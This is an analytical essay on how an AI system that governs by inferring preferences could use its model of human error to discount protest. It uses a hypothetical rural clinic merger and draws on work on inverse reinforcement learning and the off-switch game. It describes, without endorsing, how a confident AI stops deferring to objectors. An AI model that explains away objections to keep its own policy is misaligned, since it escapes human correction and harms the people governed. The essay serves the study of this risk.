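# How an AI administrator's model of human error can explain protest away

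## What protest can tell an AI that governs by inferring preferences

An AI administrator is an AI system that sets or runs public policy and tries to do what the governed population wants. Nobody can fully specify what a population wants, so the system would have to infer much of it from what people do, including how they vote, which services they use, what they complain about and when they protest. But people also misjudge consequences, act on old information and keep up habits that do them no good, so their behavior reflects both their preferences and their errors. An AI that learns from behavior therefore needs an error model, which is an assumption about how the two combine.

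The AI's model of human error matters most when people object. If the model allows for confused or misled crowds, the AI can treat a protest against a policy as a symptom of confusion, rather than as evidence that the policy is bad for the protesters, and continue the policy. It can do this without hostility to the protesters and without making a calculation error. The problem is partly one for machine learning, where researchers study how to infer goals from behavior, and partly the much older question of when a government may discount what its citizens say they want.

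### Working back from behavior to preferences

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. This approach is vulnerable to mistakes in the rule. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a boat-racing game in which the AI player never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it collect points by crashing around in circles. There are many more ways to get the scoring rule wrong in public policy.

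Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would account for observed behavior. Copying what people do would be easier, but an AI administrator would have to do better than the people it learns from and act in situations they have never faced, and copying is little use for either. Armstrong and Mindermann had a similar use in mind. They expect AI systems to take on tasks ranging from driving cars to planning cities and evaluating policies.

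Suppose a resident drives past the nearest clinic every month to reach one farther away. The earliest methods for inferring preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann trace to papers by Ng and Russell in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng in 2004, look for the reward function under which a person's behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. By that standard, she prefers the far clinic. Later methods allow for slips by assuming that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so small mistakes are common and serious ones are rare. Researchers call such people noisily rational. Under this assumption, a single trip past the near clinic might be a slip, but twenty hardly could be, so the AI again concludes that she prefers the far one.

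Now suppose she wrongly believes that the near clinic has closed. She will drive past it twenty times, each time because of that one false belief. An AI that assumes noisy rationality will grow steadily more certain of a preference she does not have. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues showing that people make systematic errors, and that these repeated errors bias an inference that expects only random ones.

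The technical name for the error model is the "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns behavior. Any account of a person is then a pair, one preference and one error model that together reproduce what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair a decomposition. Why the AI cannot do without the second half of the pair is clear from the formula for how probable some behavior is if a person has a certain preference, which is a sum over all the error models the AI considers:

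P(behavior | preference) = Σ P(behavior | preference, error model) × P(error model)

The upright bar means "given". The last term is the probability the AI assigns to each error model in advance. Without it, the AI can't compute the sum or infer preferences from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observation alone cannot settle which pair of error model and preferences is right, so somebody has to build in an assumption.

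### The clinic merger

Suppose an AI administrator that runs health care in a rural district considers merging the local clinics into one regional hospital. From what it has learned about the residents, it estimates a 90% chance that the merger would leave them better off (utility +1) and a 10% chance that it would leave them worse off (utility −1). Going back to the old clinics has a utility of 0. The merger's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the AI goes ahead, and residents then protest.

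These numbers are based on the assumption that all residents share the same interests. In any real district, some people would gain from a merger like this and others would lose. The assumption keeps the arithmetic short, and the difficulty with protest arises even when everyone's interests coincide.

The clinic merger is hypothetical, and no government is known to have given an AI this much authority. The United Arab Emirates has perhaps the boldest plans. In April 2026 its prime minister announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The Cabinet approved a strategy for this in November, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*. People still make the decisions at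 the top. When AI tools shaped the discussion at Abu Dhabi's Executive Council in September, the Crown Prince gave the approvals, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting to use agentic* (2026). Albania's AI "minister", Diella, has a smaller role than its title suggests. It technically remained a chatbot in February, as Shehu (2026) notes in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, and by August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee public tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

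### Why an AI unsure of its objective has a reason to listen

Researchers use a formal model called the assistance game to study whether an AI that is 90% confident still has much use for the residents' opinion. The game has two players, a human and an AI, and the human's utility is the payoff for both. The human acts on that utility, at least approximately, but cannot write it out in full. The AI does not know the utility, so it starts with a probability distribution over what the utility might be and learns from what the human does. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a small game of this type to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off.

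The AI's uncertainty affects what it does only if it can still learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with no chance of finding out more about its objective behaves exactly as if its average estimate were certain. Such an administrator would treat the merger as worth 0.8 and complete it.

The AI does better on average if it can learn from protest. Suppose residents object whenever, and only when, the merger leaves them worse off, and the AI reverses the merger when they do. Nine times in ten, nobody objects and the merger stands, for +1. One time in ten, residents object and get their clinics back, for 0 instead of −1. The average rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The gain shrinks as the AI becomes more confident (at 99% it is only 0.01), but it reaches zero only when the AI is certain. Free information cannot, on average, make a rational decision-maker worse off, a general result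 that economists and decision theorists call the non-negative value of information.

All of this assumes that residents object because the merger hurt them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person switching a machine off with lightning doing the same. Lightning strikes regardless of what the machine was about to do, so the machine can't learn from it whether its plan was good. In their account, an AI has an incentive to defer to people, letting their objection decide the action instead of acting on its own estimate, only if it is uncertain about what they want and assumes they are effective at choosing what serves those wants. An AI could therefore remain just as uncertain and still stop deferring to protest, if its error model treated the protest as more like the lightning than the person.

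### How far a protest should move the estimate

Real protests fall somewhere between the perfectly reliable objector and the lightning. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how far each one should move the AI. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and in this form the rule is a single multiplication:

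odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the administrator, it is the probability of a protest if the policy is bad, divided by the probability of a protest if the policy is good.

A smoke alarm shows how this works. Suppose a kitchen catches fire on one morning in a thousand, which gives odds of 1 to 999. The alarm sounds on 90% of mornings with a fire and 1% of mornings without one, so the likelihood ratio is 90. When it sounds, the odds of a fire rise to 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%, and anyone upstairs ought to go and look. But suppose they then smell burnt toast, which sets off this alarm almost every time. The alarm is now about as probable without a fire as with one, so the likelihood ratio drops to about one and the probability of a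 fire returns to roughly one in a thousand.

Statisticians call this explaining away. When one cause accounts for the evidence, the evidence becomes a weaker sign of the other cause. Once toast explains the smoke alarm, the alarm is no longer a reason to suspect a fire, though the toast does not prove that the kitchen is safe. If a fire does break out while someone is making toast, the alarm will not help them detect it.

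In the district, the odds that the merger has harmed residents start at 1 to 9. Suppose that a protest of this size would follow 90% of harmful mergers and 5% of beneficial ones. The likelihood ratio is then 18, so the odds become 18 to 9 and the probability of harm rises from 10% to 67%. The merger now has an expected value of about −0.33, and the AI should restore the clinics. The break-even ratio is 9. A protest with a ratio between 1 and 9 makes the AI less confident that the merger is beneficial but does not lead it to restore the clinics.

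### Four readings of the same protest

The 90% and 5% figures come from the AI's error model. An AI that viewed the residents differently would assign different figures to the same crowd, and the administrator could take any of four views of that crowd.

A protest is, most plainly, evidence of harm. Residents may know something that the AI does not, such as that the last bus to the regional hospital leaves at 4 p.m. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that even a machine that knew a person's utility function exactly could choose something disastrous because it lacked a fact that the person had.

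The protest may also be noise, since crowds gather for reasons that have little to do with the policy, such as a warm Saturday, a rumor, or a slow news week. The more turnout depends on chance, the less the probability of a protest depends on whether the merger was good, and the closer the ratio comes to one.

An AI that reads the protest as bias assumes that the residents are making a consistent error. Armstrong and Mindermann mention loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, among the known departures from rationality. Residents who were loss-averse enough would march to keep a familiar clinic even if the new hospital served them better. A larger crowd would then add little evidence about what they prefer, since everyone in it would have the same bias, much as the twentieth trip past the near clinic added no evidence to the first.

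The AI might also attribute the protest to manipulation by someone with a stake in the old clinics, such as the landlord or an opposition party, who spread false claims and paid for the protesters' coaches. It would then treat turnout as a measure of the organizer's reach rather than as evidence against the merger, because the organizer would have opposed a good merger just as readily.

The readings can overlap, since a landlord may pay for the coaches and the people on them may still be right about the hospital. But noise, bias and manipulation can each make a protest weaker evidence of harm by giving it another possible cause, and even a small probability of one can change the AI's decision. In the example above, a protest had a 90% probability after a harmful merger and 5% after a good one. If the AI, before anyone protests, also gives a 10% probability to some outside cause that would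 bring the crowd out whether the merger was good or bad, those figures rise to 91% and 14.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 6.3, which is below break-even, so the AI lets the merger stand. Any probability above roughly 5% for the outside cause would have led to the same decision. At 50%, the AI would put the probability of harm after the protest at 17%, compared with 67% if it had no such suspicion.

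## Why behavior alone cannot separate preference from error

In the clinic example, the decision depended on how often a protest like this one would follow a merger that was good for the residents. An AI administrator could learn that rate from experience only if it already knew which mergers were good, and that depends on what the residents want. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of watching, however long or in however many settings, can resolve this circularity.

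### Any preference fits any behavior

Their proof assumes that the AI knows the person's surroundings perfectly and knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Machine-learning researchers call such a complete rule for acting a "policy", in a sense unrelated to public policy. The AI still has to split this policy into a reward function and an error model, or planner.

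Theorem 1 in their paper is that for every behavior and every reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the behavior. The theorem also shows that for any planner that could produce the behavior, some reward function leads it to do so. Behavior alone therefore rules out no preferences and very few error models.

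So the district's residents might want the old clinics back, longer journeys, or no doctors at all. For each of these preferences, some error model predicts that people who hold it would march against the merger exactly as the residents did.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which actions are best, so nobody needs to know the scale. Other ambiguities disappear once an observer has watched a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe may remain, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is. They regard it as an instance of a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

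### What the ambiguity could cost

A theorem from a related problem rules out any cautious action that would work tolerably well whatever people prefer, so an AI cannot rely on one to limit the harm from not knowing their preferences. The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose readings of their own reward may be false. In one example, a household robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum score. If the robot does not know which kinds of false reading are possible, it cannot tell whether to distrust that score or the scores it gets for baking cakes.

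They measure the damage as regret, which is how much less value an action yields than the best available one. Suppose the administrator scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and two accounts of the residents fit their behavior. The merger is worth 1 and the old clinics 0 on the first account, and the values are reversed on the second. Keeping the merger gives a regret of 0 if the first account is right and 1 if the second is. Restoring the clinics gives a regret of 1 if the first is right and 0 if the second is. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 0.5 on either account, and no other choice has a lower expected regret in its worst case.

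Everitt and colleagues prove the general version in the same way. They pair every reward function with its reversal and show that both fit the same observations. Whatever a course of action gains under one, it loses under the other, so the worst-case regret of anything the machine does is at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the bound to an AI that infers preferences from behavior. An administrator could dismiss the reversed account as highly improbable, and would usually be right to, but it would need grounds other than the behavior.

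### Four short explanations of one protest

An error model that produces the same behavior whatever a person wants looks contrived. Scientists usually reject contrived theories by applying Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory among those that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this rule makes it possible to infer preferences from behavior. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

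The rule fails because some absurd explanations are extremely short. The table applies four of them to the clinic protest. Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the top three rows degenerate.

| What the residents want | How they choose | What the AI makes of the march |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing. Every outcome scores zero. | They do what they do, whatever they want. | It has no bearing on the merger, since no outcome is better than any other. |
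| To do, at each moment, exactly what they are doing. | They take the action with the highest immediate score. | They are marching, so they already have all they want. |
| To do anything except what they are doing. | They take the action with the lowest immediate score. | Marching is what they want least, so stopping the march would help them. |
| The opposite of what a sensible observer would suppose. | They pursue it exactly as badly as ordinary people pursue ordinary wants well. | The merger is probably good for them. |

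The degenerate pairs are short because each consists of the behavior plus a line or two of program. Every other explanation must also produce the behavior when its error model is run on its preference, so none can be much shorter than the behavior, and therefore none can be much shorter than a degenerate pair.

The bottom row comes from a double negation. It starts with any sensible account of the residents, reverses their preference, and has the error model reverse it back before they act. Their behavior, including their protest, stays exactly the same, and the program is barely longer.

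For a protest, this reversed pair is the most troubling of the four. In the original example, the merger began with a 10% chance of having harmed the residents, and a protest with a likelihood ratio of 18 raised that to 67%. Under reversed preferences, the merger begins with a 90% chance of harm, so the AI would never have chosen it. But the protest's likelihood ratio is now 1/18, which lowers the odds of harm from 9:1 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. The AI now favors the merger because of a protest that should have persuaded it to restore the clinics.

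### Which steps have a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. These operations include applying an error model to a preference and reversing both. They need this condition because someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description.

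They also consider several fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs among the simplest, although for two of the three this requires an extra assumption about how the planner receives its input. Limiting the complexity of only the preference or only the error model doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair already has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would probably allow mixtures, such as residents who want nothing in half of all situations and want exactly what they do in the rest.

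They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments. First, a sensible account has to state how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate accounts need none of this detail, since residents who want exactly what they do never make a mistake. Second, people disagree about which acts are mistakes, so choosing one set of judgments adds information that the behavior does not contain. Third, people have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and have not found one.

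These arguments are weaker than the proofs. If people really do want things and pursue them imperfectly, the sensible account may be the shortest program that produces their behavior, even if it is long. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible account and be slightly longer than it, so Occam's razor would favor the sensible account by a small margin.

The reversed pair would still rank close behind the sensible one. Suppose the simplicity rule halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit of program, and the reversal adds ten bits. The sensible account then starts out about a thousand times more probable. But the size of this gap, and even its direction, can depend on the programming language, and no protest could correct it, because both accounts predict every protest equally well. An administrator should worry about this problem even if the conjecture is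 false.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. They hope that a few modest assumptions would let the AI infer the rest from data.

### What economists assume

Economists have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They usually assume people are rational, which fixes most of the error model in advance, but even then behavior does not determine preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026) show this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by counting unknowns. For a world with two situations and two possible actions in each, their formula gives 11 unknown numbers describing the person's rewards, patience and beliefs about consequences, but the person's behavior provides only two numbers from which to infer them.

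A reward function that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people take it will always fit their behavior. Under this function, people value most whatever they do most, much as in the account in which residents want exactly what they do. Rawat and Rust point out that it reproduces behavior perfectly but is still not the true reward. They also show that reward functions that fit present behavior equally well can give different predictions of what people will do once their circumstances change, and a clinic merger is meant to change those circumstances.

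Economists address this problem by adding assumptions. One common assumption fixes the value of a single action in every situation. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a model built on a wrong value can fit the data perfectly and still predict badly. Another is rational expectations, which assumes that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. An AI that made this assumption about the resident who wrongly thinks the near clinic has closed would conclude that she dislikes it.

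A gentler assumption is that people start out making mistakes and learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still discovering what is good for them. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero, it can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but no method guarantees that it will learn how much better one choice is than another. If it assumes instead that the person chooses with a known amount of noise and that their estimates converge on the truth, it can learn that too.

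The difference matters to an administrator that has to weigh the residents' loss against the money a merger saves, because it needs to know how large the loss is. Each version of the assumption also treats people's later choices as better informed than their earlier ones. On this view, residents who march in the first month and quietly use the regional hospital in the twelfth have learned that the hospital was fine, but they may have just given up.

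### A bad service or a biased resident

Nobody is likely to build an AI that thinks residents want nothing, and real biases are far less extreme than those in the degenerate pairs, but an ordinary bias can be just as hard to detect. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success that the person does not know (a multi-armed bandit). The person keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and takes the option with the highest draw. They therefore try uncertain options now and then, and settle over time on the ones that seem to work. An observer sees the choices but none of the outcomes, and has to decide whether the person perceives outcomes accurately.

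The simplest bias they consider is static, meaning that it does not depend on what the person already believes. Two numbers describe it. The person registers a success as a success with probability *u*, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. The success rate they perceive is then:

perceived rate = *u* × true rate + *v* × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a resident registers only half of her good outcomes and never mistakes a bad one for a good one, so *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0. If a service works 80% of the time, she sees it work 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. A resident with perfect perception sees the same thing when using a service that really works 40% of the time. The bias applies to every service the first resident uses, so an alternative that works 60% of the time looks to her like one that works 30% of the time. If the two residents start with the same beliefs, they will make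 the same choices with the same probabilities, however long anybody watches.

Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds for any static bias in their model. No method that looks only at choices can beat a coin toss at telling such a pair of people apart, and an observer who starts out thinking a bias is 50% likely will still think so after any number of choices. They checked the result with simulated people who each made as many as 800 choices. Two machine-learning classifiers and the mathematically optimal rule were each correct about half the time. A small language model, tested on up to 400 choices, did no better.

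Behavior can fail to reveal even a bias that leads people to the worse option. One of the simulated people registered 30% of successes and mistook 80% of failures for successes. To such a resident, a service that works 80% of the time seems to work 40% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time seems to work 50%, so she drifts toward the worse service. A clear-sighted resident whose two services actually work 40% and 50% of the time drifts the same way, but toward the better service.

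An administrator that sees residents avoiding the regional hospital can therefore explain this in two ways. Either the hospital is good and the residents overlook half of its successes, or the hospital is bad. The first explanation would call for an information campaign and the second for repairs.

Unlike the observer in the study, the administrator can look at hospital records. Biechy and colleagues find that an observer who can see the outcomes does learn to tell the two kinds of people apart. But the records help only if the hospital and the residents agree on what counts as a success. A hospital might log a successful treatment for a patient who then missed the last bus and spent the night in the lobby. This problem doesn't arise in Biechy and colleagues' model because everyone in it wants the same thing, a success. In the district, deciding what counts as a success is part of working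 out what the residents want, which is the problem the AI started with.

### Revealing a bias by forcing failures

Confirmation bias is the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In the model that Biechy and colleagues use, this bias grows with confidence, so the surer people are of an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. They can settle on a poor option and never leave it. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased people lost 17 times as much value as unbiased ones. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching.

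An observer who can interfere can detect the bias if the person is already confident enough in some option. The observer makes that option fail every time. An unbiased person notices and switches to another option, while a biased person keeps perceiving successes and stays. In the simulations, when the observer also dictated which option the person used, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to identify the bias with 95% accuracy. When people could choose freely, it took 27 rounds, but an unbiased person switched early and experienced only about 10 failures.

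The test depends on failures that the person mistakes for successes. The resident with *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0 always registers a forced failure as a failure, just as her clear-sighted counterpart does, and Biechy and colleagues prove that the test is uninformative in her case. When a static bias has *v* above zero, forced failures do produce a difference in behavior, but nobody has yet worked out how large it is.

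To run this test on patients, a government would have to cancel a resident's appointments or turn her away at the door sixteen times in a row to see whether she came back. Biechy and colleagues consider this far too disruptive for real use. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and would limit such studies to low-stakes settings where people have consented.

The test would also give distorted results in public services. A patient who returns after sixteen failures may have nowhere else to go, especially once the local clinics have closed, and the test would count her lack of alternatives as a bias. To find out whether residents are irrationally attached to the old clinics, the AI would have to make those clinics fail, so it would need to run the test before the merger. Residents who learned of the test would then have another good reason to protest.

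Watching the whole district at once may help a little. Biechy and colleagues suggest that the choices of many people who use the same services could reveal how good the services are. But they note that, without some limit on what the services might be like, a biased population can look exactly like an unbiased one in different circumstances.

### Where people agree about one another's mistakes

People separate wants from mistakes every day, but they do not do it from behavior alone. Someone who sees a neighbor run for a train and miss it does not wonder whether she wanted to miss it, and any other onlooker would say the same. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgments, and point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Since the behavior fits any preference, people who reach the same verdicts from it must share normative assumptions that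 they did not get from the behavior.

Residents' statements about what they want are behavior too. A placard that reads "Give us back our clinics" is evidence that they want the clinics back only if people tend to mean what they write. Almost everybody would accept that assumption, but an AI that suspects the landlord of printing the placards no longer makes it.

Better evidence might come from how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confident play that his hand is better. Here the two motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which motive she had, but only if they already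 knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

A more practical answer is that language models have already learned these shared judgments from the human writing in their training data. An administrator built on one would probably never conclude that the residents want nothing, or want the opposite of what they shout. However well such models judge particular biases, this would rule out the absurd accounts by importing the normative assumptions of the people who wrote the text. The AI would still have to choose among accounts that all sound sensible. The residents may value a doctor who has known them for twenty years, or they may be clinging to what is familiar and would be happier at the hospital within a month. People commonly say both things about each other, and both fit the same march.

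So it matters whether people still agree when the accounts are this close, and there is good evidence that they often do not. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people from a single culture disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Asking people to assess themselves does not solve the problem, because even the order of the questions can change what they report about their values, and they are unaware of some of their own biases.

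Protest seems to make the disagreement worse. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *They Saw a Protest*, showed people the same video of a demonstration, telling half that the demonstrators were opposing abortion outside a clinic and the other half that they were opposing the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy outside a campus recruitment center. Viewers with opposing cultural outlooks who had heard the same story disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did viewers with the same outlook who had heard different stories. The experiment tested judgments about what the demonstrators did, not whether they were rational. But people are unlikely to agree more easily on whether a crowd is mistaken about its own interests, which, unlike obstruction, a camera cannot record.

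An AI that learned its normative assumptions from a divided district would have to side with one group or average their views, and averaging is not neutral. Suppose nine in ten residents think the marchers know what they want, and one in ten is sure that agitators would have brought out the same crowd against any merger. The average assigns a 10% probability to an outside cause, which was enough in the clinic example for the AI to let the merger stand.

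## Protest treated as random noise

If an AI administrator believes a protest is mistaken, the mildest explanation it can give is that people make errors at random. This explanation doesn't require the residents to share a bias or to have been misled. Most systems that learn from human choices already assume random error, in the noisily rational form described above. The assumption also determines exactly how much each objection should count.

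### What one objection is worth

Researchers also call the noisily rational model the Boltzmann model, after a formula in physics. A person choosing among several options picks each one with a probability proportional to

exp(value of the option / beta)

where beta is the noise level. When beta is zero, she always takes the best option. As it grows, differences in value matter less, until she is choosing at random. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. It also underlies the usual way of training language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. (Pitis writes beta the other way round, so that a high value means a rational person.)

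One argument for the exponential assumes that how much more often a person picks one option than another depends only on the gap in value between them, and that she picks better options more often. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, the odds of her picking the best over the worst must equal the odds of the best over the middle one, multiplied by the odds of the middle one over the worst. So when the gaps add, the odds must multiply, and only an exponential does that. Pitis credits this step to Luce's 1959 work. Luce wanted to model human choice, whereas Pitis uses the argument to decide how a machine ought to choose. Neither use shows that people actually choose this way.

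In the clinic example, a resident compares the merger, which is worth +1 or −1 to her, with the old clinics, which are worth 0. She objects to a harmful merger with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/beta)) and to a beneficial one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1/beta)). Dividing one by the other gives

likelihood ratio of one objection = exp(1/beta)

At a beta of 0.5, she would object to 88% of harmful mergers and 12% of beneficial ones, a ratio of 7.4. Her objection then raises the probability of harm from 10% to 45%. At a beta of 5, she would object to 55% of harmful mergers and 45% of beneficial ones, a ratio of only 1.2, and her objection raises the probability of harm to 12%. Both ratios are below the break-even value of 9, so the merger stands in either case.

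The ratio depends on the stakes as much as on beta. If the merger were worth +2 or −2 to her, the ratio would be exp(2/beta), which is 55 at a beta of 0.5, and her objection alone would be enough to restore the clinics. An AI that underestimates how much the clinics matter to people will therefore overestimate how much of their protest is noise.

The result also depends on how the AI counts her options. Pitis notes that the condition that justifies the exponential fails when some options are near-duplicates of others. Suppose the AI lists marching, signing a petition and writing a letter as three separate options, each worth the same to her as objecting was before. At a beta of 0.5, the predicted share of beneficial mergers to which she objects in some form rises from 12% to 29%, because there are more ways to object by accident. The likelihood ratio of an objection falls from 7.4 to 3.3,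 and the probability of harm after it falls from 45% to 27%.

Someone has to choose beta, which in standard training from human feedback is one fixed number for the overall noisiness of people's judgments, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). The paper proposes adjusting beta so that less faithful judgments count for less. An administrator with the same freedom could set beta to treat protests as noisier than, say, clinic attendance. Every objection would then lose weight without anyone having examined what the objectors said.

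### The off-switch game

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how noise affects a machine's decision to defer. The machine is considering an action whose utility to the person is U. It moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

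The paper's first theorem covers a perfectly rational person, who switches the machine off exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The incentive to wait is the smaller of two quantities, the harm that waiting would avoid and the benefit it would secure, each weighted by its probability. In the clinic example, these are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the incentive is 0.1, which is the gain from 0.8 to 0.9 that an administrator could expect from perfectly reliable objectors.

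Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a machine that is certain of U will wait only for a person who never makes a mistake, because any mistake would replace the right action with a wrong one.

Their second theorem allows for mistakes. It assumes that the person is noisily rational and that the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (person's average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

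Responsiveness is how fast the probability that the person approves the action rises as the action gets better for her. Responsiveness multiplied by the machine's uncertainty is what the machine gains from her knowledge. The part after the minus sign is what the machine would lose if her decision had nothing to do with U, as when lightning strikes the switch. The machine does better by waiting only when the gain is larger than the loss.

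A bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 matches the mean and spread of the administrator's belief about the merger, and gives a 9% chance of harm. The formula then yields these values for one resident:

| Noise level (beta) | Gain from the resident's knowledge | Loss from arbitrary overruling | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.073 | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.176 | −0.075 |
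| 5 | 0.018 | 0.368 | −0.350 |

At a beta of 0.5, the resident's knowledge is worth about as much as a perfectly rational person's. But she would overrule the administrator 22% of the time, compared with 9% for the rational person, and most of the extra cases would be mistakes.

### One resident against a confident administrator

The threshold for deferring is easier to see with the original two outcomes. Suppose the administrator lets one representative resident decide, and she is right with probability *q* whether the merger is good or bad. The merger then goes ahead in a share *q* of the good cases and 1 − *q* of the bad ones, so the expected value is 0.9*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*), or *q* − 0.1. Going ahead without her is worth 0.8. The administrator should therefore defer only if it thinks she is right at least 90% of the time, which matches its own confidence that the merger is good. In the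 Boltzmann model, this requires a beta of about 0.455 or less.

The more confident the administrator is, the more accurate a resident must be before it defers to her. If it were 99% sure of the merger, it would defer only to a resident who was right 99% of the time, which requires a beta of about 0.22. It could therefore stop deferring to a resident whose judgment was as good as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which an AI is plainly right not to defer. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car's task is clear and a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving. The researchers add that the same argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because what matters is the passenger's capacity to reason. But the formula's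 only measure of that capacity is beta. A sufficiently confident administrator will treat a competent adult as the car treats the toddler, whether or not its confidence is justified.

Making the administrator less certain can also make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, a machine created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but reduced its value, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

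### What later work leaves of the result

The second theorem assumes that the machine's belief follows a bell curve and that human error is Boltzmann noise, assumptions that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls typically unrealistic. That paper derives the machine's behavior for any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that five summary statistics determine it. The trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the person's errors therefore does not depend on those two assumptions.

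In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) makes the more basic objection that the theorem about rational people relies on "implausibly strong assumptions" about the machine as well as the person. The machine has to maximize expected utility and be certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An AI built to be especially wary of worst cases may not maximize expected utility, and may turn down free information because it might be misleading. The condition about Bayes' rule is hard for any real system to meet, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable.

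Neth's other argument concerns people's signals. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and letting a perfectly reliable Alice decide has one of 40.5. But Rob might mishear her answer, or she might lie or deceive herself. If Rob puts the chance of a misleading answer above about 1.2%, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

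In the clinic example, the administrator would tolerate a 10% error rate at the same level of confidence. The difference comes from the stakes. Alice gains 45 on average if she likes the hotel and loses only 5 if she doesn't, so wrongly canceling the booking does far more harm than wrongly making it. The clinic's gains and losses are equal. An administrator that expects large benefits and only small harms from its policies will stop deferring to the public even if it doubts them only slightly.

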